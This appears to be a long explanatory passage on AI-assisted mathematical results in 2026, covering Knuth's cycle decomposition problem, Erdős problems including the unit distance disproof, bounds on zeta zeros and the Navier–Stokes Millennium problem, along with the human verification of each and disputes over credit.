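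In the other two cycles, such excursions start from three points of the starting row, and the three paths share the remaining rows. The proof tracks which excursion occupies which position in each row, to show that the paths never meet and that together they visit every position. It then checks the order in which they return. For m = 8, the third cycle visits the starting row in the order 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, which is not quite numerical but still forms a single loop. The details depend on whether m/2 is odd or even. They also require m to be at least 8, since for m = 6 two of the five exceptional rows in the third cycle would coincide. The individual solutions that Stappers and Claude had found cover m = 4 and m = 6.

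### A simpler rule and a longer proof

Keston Aquino-Michaels also worked on the problem in March, using GPT and Claude as two agents that shared data. This produced another rule for odd m and a rule for even m that Knuth describes as elegant and considerably simpler than the one from GPT-5.3-Codex. Aquino-Michaels also found a relevant article, which Knuth had missed, about paths that share no arcs in similar grids. Knuth was most pleased with the analysis in Aquino-Michaels's 20-page paper of how the two models had worked together.

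The simpler rule for even m had no proof at first, though Aquino-Michaels had tested it up to m = 2,000. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) write in *Stellar Colosseum* that a proof for all even m was still missing when they took it up as a test for their system. By September they had reported a 46-page draft of a proof, along with a 75-page draft for a second simple rule, which came from a note by Michael Brenner and three Google researchers.

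Stellar Colosseum is a program from Google Research that organizes many calls to a language model, in this case Gemini. Some calls propose proof strategies, others look for errors in them, and others merge the strategies while keeping a record of the objections. Once a strategy is concrete enough, the system breaks the proof into sections and notes which sections depend on which. It can then work on independent sections in parallel and redo a faulty one without starting over. At the end, several calls review the assembled proof, and the system sends it back if they find even one fatal defect.

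Lin and colleagues chose Knuth's problem to see whether the system could write a proof much longer than a typical model response. The rules for even m are short, but they have exceptions at the edges of the grid, and a proof has to handle how these exceptions interact for every even m. Even so, 46 pages is long for the simpler rule, since the proof of the complicated rule from GPT-5.3-Codex takes 14. Some of the length may come from how the system writes, but a rule that is easy to state can also be awkward to prove. Knuth made a similar remark about Exocija's rule.

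Both long texts are drafts in ordinary mathematical prose, and the system's reviewers are also model calls. Lin and colleagues point out that failing to find a defect doesn't establish correctness. The drafts are therefore weaker evidence than a Lean proof, but the answer to Knuth's question doesn't depend on them. Besides GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, there is Park's March paper, which covers every m from 3 up with its own rules and has a Lean formalization. His rule for even m differs from the obvious rule only in layers 0, 1 and 2. It has two versions, depending on the remainder when m is divided by 6, and he gives the solution for m = 4 separately.

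| Rule | Values of m | Origin | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's | Odd | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Knuth, by 2 March; in Lean by Morrison, 4 March |
| Exocija's | Odd | Exocija, by 6 March | Exocija with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 6 March |
| Ho's | Even, from 8 | GPT-5.3-Codex, by 4 March | GPT-5.4 Pro, 6 March |
| Park's | All, from 3 | Park, March | Park, March, also in Lean |
| Aquino-Michaels's | Even | GPT and Claude, March | 46-page draft by Gemini, by September |
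| Brenner and colleagues' | Even | Note from 2026 | 75-page draft by Gemini, by September |

### More than three dimensions

Knuth's question extends to d dimensions. The grid has m vertices along each of d axes, d arcs leave every vertex, and the task is to split all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Mathematicians call this wrap-around grid a directed torus.

*Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (Park, 2026) settled the five-dimensional case for odd m in April, and *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) settled the seven-dimensional case for odd m a month later. Both results are formalized in Lean. Park concentrated on prime dimensions because solutions in a and b dimensions can be combined into one in a × b dimensions, while each prime seemed to need its own construction. In seven dimensions,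 one method covers every odd m from 7 up. Park shows that it can't work for m = 3 or m = 5, so he handles those cases with explicit tables, which Lean checks.

In a revision dated 17 September, Park proves a much more general result: a solution exists in every dimension from 2 up and for every m from 3 up. A theorem about all these dimensions has to exclude m = 2, because the three-dimensional grid has no solution in that case.

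The proof builds the grid one dimension at a time. It starts from a single circle of m points with d parallel arcs from each point to the next, one for each cycle. Park then splits this direction into two. Each point of the circle becomes a circle of m points, and at each old point some of the cycles step in the first new direction while the rest step in the second. Suppose a cycle steps in the second direction K times during one trip around the old circle. If K and m have no common factor greater than 1, the cycle closes only after m trips and visits all m² points; otherwise it breaks up into several loops.

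With d = 2, one cycle can take the second direction once per trip, and the other cycle can take it m − 1 times. Both 1 and m − 1 are relatively prime to m, so both cycles are Hamiltonian. This is the serpentine pattern that Claude found in its third exploration.

For larger d, Park repeats the splitting d − 1 times, until each direction has a single arc at every vertex. The steps are hard to choose because every K must be suitable at once, and the number of cycles that can take each direction at a given point is fixed. Park proves that every K can be made to differ from a multiple of m by 1 or 2. This is enough for odd m, because neither 1 nor 2 shares a factor greater than 1 with m. For even m, a difference of 2 does not work, and the choice of steps must also satisfy a parity condition, which Park can meet directly when d is even.

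When m is even and d is odd, the parity of the number of loops is an obstacle, as it was in three dimensions. From seven dimensions up, Park avoids it by starting with one loop too many, so that one of the d cycles consists of two loops. He keeps the extra loop through all the splits, then joins the two loops at the end by rearranging arcs among three of the cycles. This changes the arcs at m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, however many dimensions there are. For m = 4, that is 39 of the 16,384 vertices in the seven-dimensional grid. Three and five dimensions need separate constructions.

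Park mentions no help from a language model in the abstracts and introductions of his four papers. In the March paper, he describes Knuth's note and Aquino-Michaels's work as independent of his own. But he reports in the seven-dimensional paper that a computer search produced the tables of numbers behind its general method. The four papers are therefore poor evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, although they answer the question that Claude helped make known.

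The general theorem implies that d is the smallest number of arcs whose removal can destroy every Hamiltonian cycle. Removing fewer than d arcs leaves at least one of the theorem's d cycles intact, because those cycles share no arcs. Removing all d arcs out of a single vertex leaves no Hamiltonian cycle. In Knuth's original grid, d is three.

Park leaves open whether the repair for even m and odd d, which changes on the order of m³ vertices, could be done by changing only on the order of m². He also leaves open how quickly a computer can find the next step of a cycle when m and the coordinates are very large. Grids with unequal sides are harder, since some have no solution. A directed 3 × 4 grid has no Hamiltonian cycle, and a 3 × 6 grid has one but can't be split into two such cycles. Park asks which grids with unequal sides his method of splitting directions could handle in higher dimensions.

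## Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

A friend of Knuth's typed his problem into Claude. Many of the other early AI results of 2026 also began with volunteers posing questions to public chatbots, and most of the questions came from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems.

### Bloom's list and its first AI claims

Bloom put a couple of hundred problems online in early 2023, mainly for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 entries changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function, and amateurs began discussing proofs there with professionals such as Terence Tao. A year later the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

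In 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on this list "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as Smithsonian Magazine reports.

Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price ran into the same trouble after they started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made no progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Their Christmas claim on Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers, failed within hours because of Erdős's own 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now fallen for this twice and asked the site's users to search the literature on open problems more thoroughly.

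### Problem 728

Their next claim held up, but the site's users first had to settle what the question was. Problem 728 is about when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and how large the gap a + b − n can be. For example, with n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the gap is 2 and the division works, because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. Raising a to 8 makes the gap 3, and the division fails because the ratio is 4.5.

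On 4 January Barreto posted a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and Aristotle had formalized in Lean. But the website's wording was vague, and the forum decided that he had solved only part of the intended problem. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had settled on. The model answered yes, and Aristotle produced the new Lean proof on 6 January. Sothanaphan records that some participants thought a person had supplied a mathematical idea, but that Barreto denied this and Tao supported him. The user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, found none this time.

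The theorem is that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be about any fixed multiple of log n, even if a and b must both stay well below n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which turns the question into whether one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m". Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the sum has two carries in base 2 (101 + 101), two in base 3 (12 + 12) and one in base 7, which matches the factorization of "10 choose 5", 252 = 2² × 3² × 7.

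The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries in every prime base up to 2k. Larger primes impose no condition on m. In base p, a digit of at least p/2 always produces a carry, and most numbers have many such digits. The proof counts the exceptions between M and 2M, which either produce too few carries or have an unusually high power of p dividing one of the next k numbers. For large M, the exceptions for all primes up to 2k together don't fill the interval, so a suitable m exists.

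Mathematicians had already come close to this argument. Carl Pomerance had studied the divisors of "2m choose m" in 2015, and when forum participants wrote to him, he replied that a modification of his proof should give a similar result. AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401 on 10 and 11 January. Both follow from variations of the proof for 728, so the solutions to these three problems on Bloom's list rest on roughly one idea.

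### Price's loop and Problem 1196

Price asks a chatbot for a solution, pastes the answer into a fresh chat and asks it to find mistakes, and repeats this until a version looks workable. AI companies automate the same kind of loop. Price studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing, and he says he can't verify the final proofs himself. Barreto helps him find mathematicians willing to check them.

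One of their more significant results is on Problem 1196, in a paper they wrote with six others. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026) studies primitive sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Such a set is measured by the sum of 1/(a log a) over all its members a. Jared Lichtman, one of the six, had proved earlier that the primes give the largest possible sum, about 1.637. Problem 1196 asks what happens if every member is at least x. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that the sum is then at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best proved limit was Lichtman's, about 1.399. The new paper proves the conjecture and shows that the excess over 1 is at most of order 1/log x.

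The proof uses random chains of divisors. From 12, a chain moves to 6, 3 or 4 by dividing by 2, 4 or 3. The moves to 6 and 3 each have probability log 2/log 12, about 28%, and the move to 4 has probability log 3/log 12, about 44%. The probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. For any two numbers on a chain, one divides the other, so a chain can meet a primitive set at most once.

One can also picture water flowing from every number down to its divisors. If each number a passes on 1/(a log a), it receives almost exactly that amount from its multiples. No water passes through two members of a primitive set. If all the members are at least x, the water that passes through them must later flow to numbers below x. The total that crosses is only about 1, so the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set can't be much more than 1.

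Earlier proofs had in effect used a non-random chain that always removes the largest prime factor, going from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. Alexeev and colleagues write that the random version seems to have gone unnoticed since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. GPT-5.4 Pro found the initial proof of the conjecture in an autonomous run, and a similar run settled Problem 1217. On other results in the paper, people contributed more of the ideas, including the chain used in a new, shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs.

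Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though several companies were working on his list. The companies had some successes too. In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

By then, some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial and that nobody had bothered to try them. Bloom responded on 16 April with a list of ten that were neither trivial nor neglected. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. The list included the unit distance problem, which was resolved about a month later.

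### Unit distances in a grid

Let u(n) be the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. For example, five points can have at most seven such pairs. Nobody knows the exact value for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast u(n) grows.

Placing n points in a line at spacing 1 gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better, because points can also be at distance 1 along diagonals. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives examples. With spacing 1/5, a point has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With spacing 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the spacing is too fine, many of these neighbours lie outside the grid. A 16 × 16 grid has 480 unit distances at spacing 1 and 976 at spacing 1/5, but only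 912 at spacing 1/√65.

With the best spacing for each n, Erdős got at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, but very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. For any fixed δ > 0, u(n) would then be less than n^(1+δ) for all sufficiently large n.

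The proved upper bound is much higher. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so any two points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. Erdős deduced from this that u(n) is at most of order n^(3/2). In 1984, Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to order n^(4/3), and nobody has improved the exponent since. In 1982, Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture, and he later raised the prize to $500.

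### From Gaussian integers to larger number fields

Erdős's grid can be described using Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. The squared distance of a + bi from zero is a² + b², which factors as (a + bi)(a − bi). Some primes also factor this way, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one of these factors of 5 by one of these factors of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65 = 5 × 13 from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and together with their rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees they make up all 16 points at that distance.

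Each additional prime that splits in two like this doubles the number of points on the circle, but it also multiplies the squared radius by that prime, so the grid must be larger. The usable primes (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) keep growing, which is why Erdős's gain over linear growth is so small.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the rational numbers by adding roots of a polynomial, and its degree measures how much larger it is. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2, so a prime splits into at most two factors. In a field of degree 2f, a prime can split into as many as 2f factors, which form f mirror-image pairs if the field is of a suitable type. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations from a single prime.

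Where unique factorization fails, these factors are often ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, rather than numbers in the field. The combinations fall into h classes, where h is the field's class number, so at least 2^f/h of them share a class. The proof uses combinations in the same class to construct numbers of length exactly 1, all with the same denominator. If 2^f isn't large enough compared with h, one can use several primes, as the model did, or high powers of a single prime, as Will Sawin of Princeton suggested after reading its proof.

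The proof next turns these numbers into points. The integers of a large number field fill the plane densely, but they form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions, where each integer has f complex coordinates, one for each pair of mirror-image ways to place the field in the complex numbers. The proof takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a finite set of points in the plane. In fields of the chosen type, a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a grid point moves the corresponding point in the plane by exactly 1, and for enough of the grid points the result is still inside the region.

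The conjecture fails because the number of points and the number of unit-distance neighbours per point both grow exponentially with f. Suppose that increasing f by 1 multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the neighbours of each by 2. Because 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each of the n points would have about n^0.1 neighbours, giving on the order of n^1.1 unit-distance pairs. The actual growth rates are much less favourable, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

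### Class field towers

This argument requires number fields of ever larger degree in which the same fixed primes all split completely. The class number and the spacing of the high-dimensional grid both depend on a quantity called the discriminant, which must grow no faster than exponentially with the degree. Otherwise, it can cancel the whole gain.

Such fields come from a class field tower, a sequence in which each field contains the one before it and no new primes divide the discriminant. Some towers stop after finitely many steps. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to show that others are infinite, using a group that describes the symmetries of the whole tower. If this group has d generators and at most d²/4 relations between them, both the group and the tower are infinite.

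Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give an example that one can check by hand. They allow only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to divide the discriminants in the tower, which gives a group with five generators and at most five relations. Forcing the prime 101 to split completely adds one more relation. Six is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower never ends. (Adding i to each field then gives the type of field that the construction needs.)

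Number theorists already knew most of these ideas. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes on another problem. The new step was to let the degree grow and apply these ideas to points in the plane.

Sawin explains why this step was hard to see. Replacing the Gaussian integers with the integers of any other fixed field and taking larger and larger regions gives Erdős's bound again. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

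### The size of the improvement

The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than 0 and infinitely many n, there is a set of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, but it gave no value for δ. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and reached δ = 0.014, partly by letting primes split a little less than completely, which makes suitable towers of number fields much easier to find.

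Even a δ of 0.014 makes a large difference only for very large n, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. An ordinary grid has more unit distances, 7,632, with only 1,296 points. The true growth rate is still unknown, because the upper bound allows a δ of up to 1/3, nearly 24 times Sawin's value.

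### What people did, and how often the model succeeded

OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model, not built for mathematics or for this question, on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. About two weeks before the announcement on 20 May, they asked the model whether Erdős was right and got back hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model produced the proof in one attempt without human help. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

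OpenAI privately asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Sellke and Sawhney approached Daniel Litt of Toronto because he knew class field towers, and he wrote that it didn't take him long to be convinced. Nine of these mathematicians then wrote the companion paper, which contains their individual comments and a shorter proof that uses simpler towers than the model's and a single split prime in place of several. In the comments, Tim Gowers called the result a milestone. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objected that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work.

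The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that a significant majority of it consists of attempts to find a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. In one passage, it noted that extremal examples might need number fields of enormous degree, and that this degree could be "a source of possible counterexamples".

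After checking the proof, OpenAI ran the problem again with different amounts of computing. Based on the company's chart, Understanding AI reports that the model solved it only about half the time even with the largest token budget. That is still good evidence that the first success was not a fluke. It doesn't show how well the model does on other hard problems, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many others were in the collection or how many the model had failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research group, has since made a benchmark of Erdős problems, for which it fixes the list in advance and reports every result.

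Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture when given a small hint. This suggests that much of the difficulty was knowing where to look.

### The Lean proof

Formalizing the disproof in Lean took longer than finding it. Kevin Buzzard describes the work in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. On 26 May, the startup Logical Intelligence told him that its system had formalized the model's paper, but the Lean proof assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. As recently as 2025, Buzzard had thought formalizing the theory behind that theorem was a fantasy.

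On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete proof that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. He had steered a newer OpenAI model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib, by comparison, had 2.3 million lines after nine years. Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible and some decent, but he ran it on his own machine and confirmed that it contained real proofs of hard theorems.

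### Sums and products

Within days of the announcement, four mathematicians used fields of growing degree against another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 55 different sums but only 19 different products. The conjecture is that a large set can't have few of both. For a set of N numbers, either the sums or the products should number at least N^(2−o(1)), which is nearly as many as there are pairs.

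Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of N real numbers with at most N^(2−c) distinct sums and at most N^(2−c) distinct products, for some fixed c > 0. They started from a known construction that multiplies every number in an interval by every number in a short geometric progression, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. That construction improves on N^2 by only a logarithmic factor, because the terms of the progression grow so quickly.

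In a number field of high degree, units work much better than the progression. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field, such as 1 + √2, whose reciprocal is √2 − 1. Far more units than powers of 2 fit into a bounded region. In a field of degree d, the construction reduces the number of products by a factor of at least 2^d. The set's size also grows exponentially with d, so this reduction is a fixed power of N, just as the number of neighbours was in the unit distance proof. The reduction is tiny, and a sketched calculation gives c = 0.00000087.

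The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, the case that mainly interested Erdős. The counterexamples need fields whose degree grows roughly like log N. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) showed in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that constructions of this type can't give counterexamples within any single fixed field, so a simple adaptation to the whole numbers won't work.

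AI inspired this result but otherwise played a small part in it. Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma that replaced a more complicated theorem. They say the main ideas were their own, and they wrote the whole paper.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Two of the results together settled three Erdős problems.

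| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Lower ceilings on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space |
| Error-correcting codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of a code with a given minimum distance |
| Group theory | A non-sofic group, one that simpler groups cannot faithfully approximate |
| Operator algebras | Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that an associated algebra determines certain groups uniquely |
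| Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum games | Proof that the chance of winning many parallel rounds of a two-player game falls exponentially |
| Lattices | Proof that even a rough approximation to the closest lattice point is hard to compute |
| Convex geometry | The largest volume of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point, in every dimension |
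| Ramsey theory | Faster growth of the triangle numbers in Erdős Problem 183 |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős Problems 146 and 180 |

Problem 183 is about how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every pair of points is joined by a coloured line. With two colours, six points are needed, and with three colours, 17. Astra proved that the required number grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

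The tokens Astra used to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at Sol's public rates. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra, which then formalized all ten arguments in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts run to 249 pages and that the Lean proofs contain no "sorry". The $2,000 covers only the problems that Astra solved. Willison (2026), who took the figure to be the cost of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many others it had paid for without getting a solution. OpenAI released the model to the public in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

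The proofs soon caused a dispute about credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from his 2016 paper and presents it as new, which he considers research misconduct. The key step for the non-sofic group combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these in the manuscript. He blamed the publicity, which claimed there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI revised that wording and planned small updates to the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

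## Long runs by teams of agents: zeros of the zeta function and the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's model found its unit distance proof in a single attempt, but in August and September, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a result that took a team of agents more than a day. Anthropic's agents used 31 million output tokens, and their work led to a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI's used about 130 billion, some 4,000 times as many, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

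### Zeros on and off the critical line

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers a + bi, which are points in a plane, a steps across and b steps up. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all its zeros lie in the strip where a is between 0 and 1. The critical line runs up the middle of this strip, at a = 1/2. The lowest zero above the horizontal axis is on this line, at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

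Each zero in the strip adds a wave whose height grows like x^a to an exact formula for the primes up to x. At x = 1 trillion, x^a is a million for a zero on the line but about 63 billion for one with a = 0.9. A zero off the line would therefore make the primes much less regular than mathematicians expect.

Computers have checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, so mathematicians have tried to prove that at least a certain share lies on it. By 2026 they had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

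Even a share of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the share is the limit of the fraction of zeros on the line up to a given height, as that height grows. Such a limit can be 100% even when there are infinitely many exceptions. For example, squares make up 0.1% of the whole numbers up to a million and 0.0001% of those up to a trillion, so in the limit 100% of whole numbers are not squares, although there are infinitely many squares. Zeros off the line could be just as sparse, and a single one would disprove the hypothesis.

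### From 650 failed ideas to a proof

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, tested ideas against known zeros and refereed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found the new bound.

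Sumner's messages during the work were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks this encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. That is plausible, since Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 got nowhere when they told it a problem was unsolved. But Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison run without the encouragement, and the second session also had many more agents working in much greater depth.

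The proof draws heavily on earlier work. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Several mathematicians have recently made these techniques work without that assumption, and Claude combined their results with those in a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

The combination uses a quadratic form, an expression like x² − y² that is positive in some directions and negative in others. Here the zeros on the line produce positive directions, and those off the line produce negative ones. Claude bounded the number of directions using only a sum and a sum of squares. For example, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be nonzero. Number theorists already knew how to compute such sums from the primes. Anthropic singles out the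 step of treating both kinds of zeros together in one form.

Claude then had subagents look for errors and counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and download 54 papers to see whether anyone had already published it. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the proof. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, did so and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Eric Easley, also on Anthropic's staff, worked with Claude on a Lean proof.

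Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof that every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line, which made the bound obsolete.

### What the Millennium problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that nobody can compress:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇ · u = 0

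Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, f is an outside force and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The terms ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The viscosity term evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space, so a fast and uneven flow can become faster still.

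Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. He left open whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. When the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the prize question.

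| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited in all directions | Smooth | Some start and some force lead to a breakdown |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Smooth | Some start and some force lead to a breakdown |

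OpenAI's system proved C and D. This does not disprove A and B, because a force can cause a breakdown that would not happen without it. The result therefore left open whether a fluid can break down by itself.

### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid recalls that ten years ago nobody believed in a breakdown for Navier–Stokes. More people expected one for the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler flow that appeared to break down in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Most specialists then followed this approach, using a computer to find a breakdown and then proving that the numerical errors don't matter.

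Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead worked by hand, on flows with an outside force. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple shortly before the flow is meant to break down. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then they add a finer one on top. After infinitely many such layers, the flow is no longer smooth.

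Each layer also requires a small correction to the force, and these corrections were the main obstacle. A ripple such as sin(1000x)/1000 is only 0.001 high, but its slope reaches 1 and changes at a rate of up to 1,000. Adding infinitely many ever finer corrections can therefore produce a rough force even if each one is tiny and smooth. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that solutions to a version of the Euler equations can break down, but the force they used was too rough for the Millennium problem.

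In the year before September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on making the force smooth. Buckmaster says they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex and made slow progress until 15 August. That day, he says, they obtained a breakdown with a smooth force for both the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid that moves because parts of it are heavier than others. They checked the proof in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first draft he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it.

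They also had a smooth force for flow through a porous material such as sand. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu explain that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled that case with a force that was smooth in space but only bounded in time. Alpöge and Buckmaster had no solution for Navier–Stokes itself. They believed they had one for a version with weaker viscosity, but hadn't finished checking it in Lean.

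### Eighty-eight hours at OpenAI

On 1 September, people at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open ones. OpenAI says it divided the agents into groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

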